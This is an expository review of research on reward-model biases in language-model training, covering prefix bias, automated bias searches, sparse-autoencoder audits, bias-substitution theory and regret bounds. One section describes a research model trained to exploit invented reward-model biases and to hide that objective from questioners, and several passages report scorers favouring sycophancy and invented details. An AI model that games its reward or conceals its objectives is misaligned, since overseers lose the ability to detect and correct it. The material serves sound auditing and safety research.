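Chatbots rarely answer in one word. The 2025 study partly addressed this by using an optimisation method from jailbreak research to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which showed similar patterns. These answers are still very different from a paragraph of medical or legal advice, where the reward may depend mainly on accuracy, tone and length. Neither study measured whether a preference between "love" and "freedom" disappears in such advice or shifts it towards other people's needs or the user's independence.

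The 2026 paper states that the bias appears in the behaviour of language models trained on these scores, but its evidence is the list of top-scoring tokens. No one has compared the results of training the same policy against a Gemma reward model and a Llama one. The controlled training runs covered only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion, so larger reward models and other values might need more or less data.

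In theory, training could amplify an inherited preference. Suppose the reward includes κ times the log-probability that the reward model's base gives an answer. Under the formula for the optimal policy, this term multiplies the odds between two answers by the base model's odds raised to the power βκ. If the policy starts from the same base, which favours "Love" over "Freedom" by 3 to 1, and βκ = 1, the term raises that preference to 9 to 1. The KL penalty does not reduce the original 3 to 1 preference, because it measures distance from the starting policy. Nobody has estimated κ for a real reward model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

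### When the preference data overrides the base model

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied a different bias and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its source. They trained reward models on public preference data, then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer. They measured how often a reward model preferred an answer with one prefix to the identical answer with another, which would be half the time for an unbiased model, and how much the prefixes lowered its accuracy on pairs of different answers.

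Their main example was a model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes as preferences. It preferred an answer that began "I am a woman." to the same answer without a prefix in 98.8% of cases, and to the same answer beginning "I am a man." in 90%. A tiny but consistent difference in score could produce these win rates, but the difference was large enough to lower the model's accuracy. Without prefixes, the model agreed with the upvotes on 79% of pairs. Agreement fell to 61% when the answer with fewer upvotes began "I am a woman.", and to 64% when it began "I am black."

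Kumar and colleagues then compared seven base models. Before preference training, they asked each one directly which answer was better, and the models' biases differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After preference training, the dataset determined the direction of the bias, whichever base model the team used. Reward models trained on the Reddit forums converged, scoring "woman" above the other gender prefixes and usually "black" above the other racial ones. Training on a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic produced a different ordering, in which text without a gender prefix scored highest.

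These forum datasets had about 10,000 pairs each, far fewer than the 77,000 that failed to make Gemma and Llama converge. Both findings can be right if the outcome depends on what the preference data contains. Reddit comments differ in whether they sound personal, and upvotes may reward that, so the data could teach a reward model to value a first-person opening. Few comparisons in a general dataset depend on whether an answer favours love or freedom, so training on them would leave the base model's tendency in place. If this explanation is right, inherited preferences would persist mostly in areas the labels don't cover. It remains untested, and the two studies also measured bias differently.

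To reduce the effect of prefixes, Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of every training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and left the preference label unchanged, which teaches the model that the prefix is irrelevant. The prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training on racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less than training on the gender prefixes themselves. The retrained models still preferred answers with no prefix, which seems harmless. Developers using this method must know which irrelevant feature to vary, and the results do not show that a policy trained on the repaired score would behave differently.

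### Socially undesirable preferences

Neither love nor freedom is a bad answer, so preferring one to the other does not make a reward model unsafe. *Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested for preferences that most people would call wrong. The study converted existing datasets into pairs, such as a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, or an action that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. Five reward models and two chat models then scored the pairs.

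The gender test used 240 pairs of sentences that were identical except for a male or female pronoun. Neither version is more correct, so an unbiased scorer should prefer each about half the time. The last column converts the reported log-odds into percentages.

| Scorer | Prefers safe response | Prefers norm-following action | Correct on ethics questions | Prefers female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
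| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | 54.1% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 24% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 55.3% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 41% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 66.9% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 50% |
| Beaver 7B | 14.2% | 69.6% | 48.5% | 96% |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 41.4% | 67.5% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B (chat model) | 65.6% | 46.5% | 50.8% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (chat model) | 70.5% | 38.9% | 51.7% | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. Beaver had the best result on social norms and by far the worst on safety, so a good score in one area is little evidence of a good score in another. Its 14.2% on safety is too low to be noise. Reversing its choices would give 85.8%, higher than any other scorer, so it distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones but scores the unsafe ones higher. A reward model trained only for helpfulness could behave this way, because the unsafe response is often the one that does what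 the user asked.

A separate test offered a stereotypical sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype and one unrelated to the context. The larger Pythia model preferred the stereotype to its opposite in about 61% of pairs. Qwen preferred the unrelated sentence to the stereotypical one in about 62% of cases. A developer who measured only how often Qwen rejected stereotypes would have counted that as a success, but a policy trained on such a score might learn to give irrelevant responses.

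These scorers differ in base model, preference data and size, so the results cannot show which preferences came from pretraining. They are also old and mostly small by 2026 standards, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train a policy against any of them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined opinions on controversial topics and found that reward models represent several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the reward model to take a group's perspective was not enough to correct this.

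## Searching for biases that nobody listed

Kumar and colleagues could measure and reduce the prefix bias only because they had thought to test prefixes. Most other audits of frozen scorers also started from a suspicion, whether about negation, dialect or race. Some researchers have instead looked for biases that nobody suspected, by searching a scorer's outputs, its internal activations or the behaviour of a model trained to maximise its scores. One search from 2026 found that a leading reward model often gives an answer a higher score when its words are separated by three spaces.

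### Testing five suspects

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Long answers usually contain more information than short ones, so comparing ordinary answers would not isolate the effect of length. The team therefore built counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down. The team compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any side effect of rewriting should appear in both.

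For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The team then computed the skew (how often a scorer scores the exaggerated version higher) and the miscalibration (how often it disagrees with the human majority). Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the Skywork data, disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. For jargon and vagueness the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Lists caused the least disagreement (12.6%), because people liked them too.

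A scorer can favor a trait about as often as people do and still be wrong about individual answers. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training labels may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to exaggerate such imbalances. On the test pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choice.

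To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs. Each pair ranked the answer people had preferred above a version of the other answer with the feature exaggerated. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy. The extra pairs always penalise the feature, which helps only if the reward model had overrated it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) claims more broadly that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

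### Letting a language model propose the biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the step that depends on human suspicion. They searched Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that then ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. (A model at the top of that ranking can still have familiar faults: *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes the same model among five in which it reports persistent biases.)

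The search needs a definition of bias that a computer can check. Let A be a feature described in words, such as "ends with a joke". For many prompts x, take two versions of an answer that differ only in A. Then

R(A) = average of [ r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A) ]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A (a tie counts as half)

where r is the reward and the judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge does not.

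Wang and colleagues ran the search separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model's preferences can vary with the topic. A language model wrote the prompts for each topic, six open models answered them, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that distinguished them. The team did not mention reward models to it, so that it would not just repeat biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores so that it would look for flaws in the answers the reward model had scored highest.

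After merging similar proposals, the team had 64 candidate features per topic. A rewriting model added each feature to existing answers with as few other changes as possible, and the reward model and the judge evaluated the results. The team kept the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R and low J, used a language model to generate four variations of each, and tested those the same way. Over five rounds, this produced 320 candidates per topic.

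The team tested the best ten candidates from each topic on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies in case one of them had introduced other changes. A candidate had to show a significant effect for both the reward model and the judge, after a correction for the number of candidates. The team then removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, the effects had to hold with at least two of the three rewriting models.

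Only 10 of the 17 biases passed the final test. Not all of the other seven are false discoveries, because this test was stricter than the one before. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriting model, but the judge had no preference, so the reward model's preference is real and only the harm is unproven. For adding a "Notes:" section to code comments, the test confirmed neither the preference nor the harm. Still, a developer who had skipped the final test would have had a list with about 40% of its entries unconfirmed.

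### Triple spaces and invented quotations

Wang and colleagues first checked their measurements on seven formatting features that earlier researchers had studied. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text, which roughly matches earlier results for another reward model. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Because the team supplied the seven features, this check shows that the rewriting and scoring work, but not whether the search would have proposed those features.

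The triple spaces came from the topic of political opinions, and the search reached them by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, which led to the following series of candidates:

| Round | Candidate | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
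| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two candidates, but the search discards only a limited share of candidates in each round, so they survived long enough to lead to the third. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a method that only compared existing answers could not have found this bias. The bias also appeared in most other topics where users ask for plain conversational text.

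The search's other main finding was that, on questions about plausible but made-up events, the reward model favoured answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one example, a rewriting model added a denial by a fictitious newspaper editor, "Jane Doe". The team suspected a wider problem and wrote a broader feature by hand, "specific hallucinated details" about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people prefer the answer with the invented details.

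Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because it rarely produces the outputs they favor. The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough comparison. If one answer in a million had triple spaces and all else were equal, a reward advantage of 0.41 would raise their share to half of all answers only at β ≈ 34. If 1% of answers contained invented details, an advantage of 2.52 would do the same at β ≈ 1.8. The hallucination bias is therefore much more likely to affect a chatbot.

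### What the search can miss

By definition, the search cannot find a bias that the judge shares. If both the reward model and the judge favour sycophantic answers, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the candidate. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this preference in three judges, one of them an earlier Claude model. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and well aligned. They print examples so that readers can assess them, but unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they did not collect human ratings.

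To estimate how much the first step misses, they planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model could often name the planted feature even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share with the feature and a fair share without it. Each condition had only ten trials, so the rates are uncertain, and the test did not cover the later rounds. In a separate comparison with 320 candidates per version, five rounds of refinement found more and stronger biases than three rounds or one, but they ran each version only once.

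The judge accounts for most of the cost. In the later rounds, the search tests up to 80 candidates on 32 prompts each, or 2,560 combinations per topic. Because of the expense, the team studied only the Skywork-V2 family, and nobody knows whether the search would work as well on other reward models.

Other searches do not use the judge but cover less. The token search by Christian and colleagues needs no list of suspected biases, but it covers only very short answers. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that predict the labels, also without such a list, and found length, formatting and refusal phrases in RewardBench 2. In the benchmark's safety pairs, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. That search examined no reward model, so it shows which shortcuts predict the labels but not which ones a scorer has learned. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started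 from only 50 pairs scored by one reward model and derived six suspected biases, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these suspected biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks.

### Looking inside the scorer

A developer who has the weights can also search the scorer's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent these activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained such autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, with 32,000 features per layer.

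They first estimated how much the reward would change without each feature, using an approximation that takes little compute. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and measured the real change. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of an example answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text. Features for "Thank you. No problem!" and for telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong" raised the reward, and pasting those phrases into a conversation produced a higher reward than simply giving the correct answer.

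The features explained only part of the reward differences, and Riggs and Brinkmann do not report what percentage. When they removed the three features behind "You're right. I'm wrong", the reward fell but stayed above that of the plain answer. They also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, out of about 160,000, so they probably missed features with smaller but more frequent effects.

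A simpler method might have found some of the same biases. One reader commented on the article to ask whether the approach beats looking at high-scoring answers and guessing what they have in common. Another counted phrases in the preference data used to train the reward model. A web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199, so a text search was enough to predict the penalty. Riggs replied that the features help to show what else changes when someone edits an answer to test a guess. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and found less than with their main method, but they still consider the approach viable.

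Autoencoders may be more useful for repairing a known bias. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that differ in style to identify the responsible features, then suppressed these features whenever the reward model scored an answer. Without retraining, this raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of a benchmark. But somebody must already suspect the bias to build the pairs.

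### An audit of the trained model

Developers can also look for a scorer's biases in a model trained with it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers at Anthropic gave a known fault to practise such audits. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that presented these biases as the results of an Oxford study. Lastly, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, partly through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward that had the same 47 biases.

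The model also exploited the other five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias, such as a preference for blocks of code, the model sometimes exploited that as well. It did this much less without the artificial documents. The model had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever its documents said that reward models favour. Marks and colleagues call this an objective, meaning only that the model acts consistently with it in many settings. They also trained the model to conceal this objective when questioned.

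Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. One of its odd behaviours was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, the teams had to trace this behaviour to the biases and identify more than 90% of them. The first three teams also received samples of the training data, in which one pretraining document in 10,000 was artificial.

| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Hours of work |
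|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature of a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Autoencoders and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | Never found them | Over 70 |

Prefilling means that the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, here a supposed private note, and lets the model continue. Team 3 did not use the weights, so the training data made the difference. Even Team 1, which succeeded quickly, probably did not need an autoencoder. When Marks and colleagues later used the team's prompt as a query for an ordinary search by meaning, one of the artificial documents ranked 20th. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the auditor had only an example of odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate, and no description to search for. Team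 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the game favoured teams with access to the data, because the documents stated the biases outright. In a real case, a bias might leave only faint traces across many examples. The four teams also differed in size and background, so the effect of access cannot be separated from that of skill.

The same group released a public version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. That model also exploited held-out biases. Having the original model write the user's part of a conversation or describe the assistant in the third person had revealed its hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. Both methods almost completely failed on the new model. Sheshadri and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that was active when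 the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical text. They did not have blind teams audit the model, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

These experiments show why auditing the scorer is not enough. The simulated reward had only 47 of the biases, so even a perfect audit of it would not have predicted the other five. But the policy was harder to examine through its answers alone. An auditor can give a reward model two recipes and compare the scores, whereas Team 4 had to guess what to ask a model trained to conceal its objective. The researchers deliberately trained the model to have that objective, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

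### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a bias that reached OpenAI's products and that hardly anyone would have put on a checklist. It reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The numbers did not seem alarming at the time.

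Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most came from the "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

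That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. According to OpenAI, the habit spread within the model, and developers then reinforced it by reusing some of the model's outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list.

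This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not include the size of the reward differences or the kind of model that computed them, so the scorer may not have been a frozen pretrained model. A simple counterfactual test would have compared the rewards for two versions of a metaphor, one with a goblin and one without. But someone would have had to think of testing for goblins, and an automated search could have proposed the test only if such creatures appeared in the sampled answers or in a later variation. OpenAI worked backwards from the finished model's behaviour, which took months. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex.

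## Why a scorer can pass an audit and still fail in training

An audit tests a scorer on a particular collection of outputs, such as the answer pairs in a benchmark. The audit distribution is the mix of outputs in that collection. The policy distribution is the mix the policy produces as it trains against the scorer, and it shifts towards high-scoring outputs. An error too rare to affect the audit result can therefore dominate the trained policy's outputs, as in the earlier example of a 1% flaw.

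The same problem arises when developers correct a bias they have found. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no benchmark computed only on the audit distribution can determine, in general, whether a correction worked.

### What a correction can do

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, so a developer subtracts a length penalty from its scores. Long answers may also hedge, explain or repeat themselves more, so if the adjusted scores stop a policy from favoring length, its answers will change in those respects too.

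The paper classifies the result by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. It looks at the changes in true quality and in other "spurious" features, which are those that make no difference to quality once the remaining features are known.

| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
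| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which audit data the developer used to estimate the size of the correction. For example, a length penalty fitted to human labels may work in a case where one fitted to a language model's labels overcorrects.

To show bias substitution, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO. The scorer was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found the preference for triple spaces. The team subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens and ran the training four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

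| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused their decline.

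How it did so is less certain. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes the policy sound more confident. But accuracy fell by much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the model get the facts right. The penalty was also heavy, so a milder one might do less damage. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.72 points to the reward, slightly more than the 2.52 points the same reward model gave for invented details.

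The team also expected length to correlate with sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, the answers that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour sycophancy. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs, which shows that optimising one feature does not necessarily change another that correlates with it.

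### A correction that worked only on the pooled data

The team also tested other researchers' published corrections, with best-of-n sampling instead of training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates how the score varies with length and removes that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

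That figure pools answers to all prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link to length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. Pooling can produce this mismatch if, for example, hard questions get both longer answers and lower scores. The correction then removes a difference between questions, which never affects the choice among answers to the same question.

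The effects on quality were mixed. The AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction the team tested, from *One Bias After Another*, improved results for four of the five reward models. Corrections can therefore work, but the drop in the pooled correlation did not show which corrections had worked.

Few developers have collected the evidence needed to tell whether a scorer that passes an audit will also work in training. Of 30 published works on correcting scorer biases, the team found that five showed a fall in true quality in at least one setting, counting the team's own retests. Another twelve reported an improvement in a trained policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure how a policy's quality changed.

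### One audit result, four outcomes

The impossibility proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* needs four premises:

1. The benchmark uses only the audit outputs. For each of them it may use the original score, the corrected score, the features and even the true quality, which real benchmarks have no direct access to. Pairwise accuracy, win rates and correlations all meet this description.
2. The trained policy depends on the starting policy as well as on the score, as the formula for the optimal policy shows.
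3. The starting policy can differ while the audit outputs stay the same. This happens whenever two developers take the same reward model from a public ranking and train different chatbots with it.
4. Removing the reward for one feature also changes whatever correlates with that feature in the starting policy's outputs, and those correlations differ between starting policies.

The benchmark gives both developers the same result (premises one and three), even though the correction can help one and harm the other (premises two and four). It therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, however many statistics it includes.

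In an example adapted from the proof, each answer has a length, a confidence and a true quality, all measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The original score is length + confidence + quality, and the corrected score is confidence + quality. In the audit data, the three quantities are uncorrelated. If they follow bell curves, the correction raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.58 to 0.71 and pairwise accuracy from 70% to 75%, so the audit shows a clear improvement.

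Now take four starting policies whose answers also follow bell curves, but where length is correlated with the other two properties. At β = 1, training moves each property's average by the sum of its correlations with everything in the score, counting its correlation with itself as 1. For example, if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, the original score moves average confidence to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

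| Long answers from the starting policy | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Confidence: original → corrected score | Quality: original → corrected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are padded | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| Are padded and hedge more | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| Are fuller and hedge more | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
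| Are fuller | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the developer removes the reward for length. That reward had kept confidence lower because longer answers hedge more, so confidence now rises from 0.5 to 1.0, even though its weight in the score is unchanged. Quality falls because the length reward had also encouraged fuller answers. All four developers would have seen the same audit result, with accuracy rising from 70% to 75%.

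### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A benchmark might still predict the outcome well for the chatbots developers actually train, but testing that requires experiments.

It also relies on audit outputs that come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If a developer samples them from the starting policy and knows β, they can instead use the formula for the optimal policy to estimate what the trained policy will produce, weighting each output by e^(β × score) separately for each prompt. This works only if the sample contains the outputs that training will make more likely. In 1,000 samples, a flaw that affects 1% of answers appears about ten times, but one that affects an answer in a million almost certainly does not appear, and weighting cannot reveal a flaw that is missing from the sample.

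A benchmark based on rankings doesn't measure the scale of the scores, even when it tests the right outputs. Doubling every score leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. For the 1% flaw with βΔ = 3, this raises the flaw's share after training from 17% to 80%. Correcting a reward model usually changes the scale of its scores, so two versions with equal accuracy can change a policy by different amounts.

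The theorem's most important limit is that it does not apply to audits that sample from the trained policy. The paper proves that measuring true quality and the spurious features in the outputs of both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcome. The measurements are hard to get in practice because somebody has to judge true quality. The result also covers only the features on the developer's list. Finally, the method compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others.

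### Distances between rewards, and what they guarantee

A different approach is to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one and derive a limit on regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects the simplest measure, the numerical difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 times the true quality are numerically almost equal, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

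STARC metrics avoid this in three steps. They first remove differences that cannot change the ranking of policies. For a chatbot that answers once, this means subtracting a constant for each prompt. They then divide each reward by its overall size, and finally measure the distance between the results. In the example above, the two rewards end up as far apart as possible.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. The upper bound means that if training moves from any policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, the distance limits how much true reward can be lost. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, a substantial loss is always possible. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, the distance used for the humanoid's CLIP reward, provides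 neither bound on worst-case regret as they define it, but has a weaker guarantee that covers only optimal policies.

These guarantees are strong, but their conditions are demanding. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable, and computing the distance requires knowing the true reward and how actions change the environment. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and nobody knows the true reward of more than a few. A developer could estimate the distance from a sample, but that estimate would also be computed on the audit distribution. It would therefore be identical in the four cases above, as would any bound derived from it. The theorems do not conflict, because a worst-case bound must be loose enough to cover the developer who loses quality.

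*Reward Bias Substitution* cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the result that bounding a reward model's expected error does not in general ensure low regret for a policy trained on it. Even with a KL penalty, regret can be high despite low expected error when the optimised policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

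A short calculation shows how much depends on coverage. Let ε be the average size of the scorer's error on the audit outputs, and suppose that no output is more than C times as likely under the trained policy as in the audit. Then

average error on the trained policy's outputs ≤ C · ε

For best-of-n sampling from the audited policy, C is at most n, so an average error of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.1 when n = 100. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, C can be as large as e^(β × the range of the scores). If the exponent is 8, C is about 3,000, and the developer would need an average error below 0.00004 for the same guarantee. If the policy can produce outputs that could never have appeared in the audit, there is no finite C and no guarantee.

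### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

These limits concern the worst case, but a developer choosing between reward models may care more about the typical case, where the evidence is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench trained the weakest policy. It also cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which benchmark scores failed to predict the outcome of training even though the starting policy stayed the same.

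RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues) reports that high scores on its benchmark may not carry over to training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models. This fits the third premise of the impossibility proof, since changing the family changes the starting policy while the benchmark stays the same. It does not prove that shifted correlations were the cause, because a reward model may also judge its own family's style of answer more reliably.

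These failures are counterexamples, so they don't show how well benchmarks predict training results on average. Among the robot scorers, more accurate CLIP rewards did train better agents, but Robometer was weak on wrong drawers despite its good overall accuracy. A low benchmark score is probably stronger evidence against a scorer than a high score is in its favor.

### A reward bias that mostly failed to reach the policy

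The gap between audit and training can also help the developer, because a policy may not learn every bias of its scorer. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a bias to test whether outsiders could detect that a company had trained on its users' private documents. They put a marker in some documents and, when the marker was present, gave slightly better feedback to answers that contained an odd pattern, such as a string of capital letters. These examples made up 1% of the data. The team trained reward models on the feedback, then trained small language models with reinforcement learning.

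The reward models clearly learned the association. When the document contained the marker, an answer with the pattern scored 0.48 higher on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 higher on a meeting-summary dataset. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making the pattern roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17% to 23% of the bias transferred to the policies, and describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel.

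A KL penalty can weaken a bias, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak transmission here. Under the penalty, the optimal policy's log-odds shift by β times the score advantage, where β is the inverse of the penalty weight. An advantage of 0.48 would produce the observed shift of 0.08 if β were 0.17. But the experiments used penalty weights of 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO, which correspond to β = 100 and β = 25. If the rewards entered training on the scale reported, the optimal policy's log-odds would have shifted by 12 or more, over a hundred times the measured effect.

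More plausible reasons are that training stopped far short of the optimum, after a single pass through the data, and that the policy had few chances to learn the pattern. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the policy produces, and a policy hardly ever produces a random string of capitals unprompted. Chen and colleagues had to add an explicit instruction to the prompts to get the policy to try it. A policy can discover a scorer's preference for long or confident answers without such an instruction, because every group of sampled answers varies in length and confidence.

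The 17% to 23% figure can't be used as a safety margin for other biases. It is a change in log-probability divided by a difference in reward, and reward has no natural unit. Doubling all scores and halving β would halve the ratio without changing the policy. Within the study, the effect also almost vanished when the planted examples made up 0.1% of the data, depended strongly on the kind of pattern, and was clear in some trained policies but undetectable in others.

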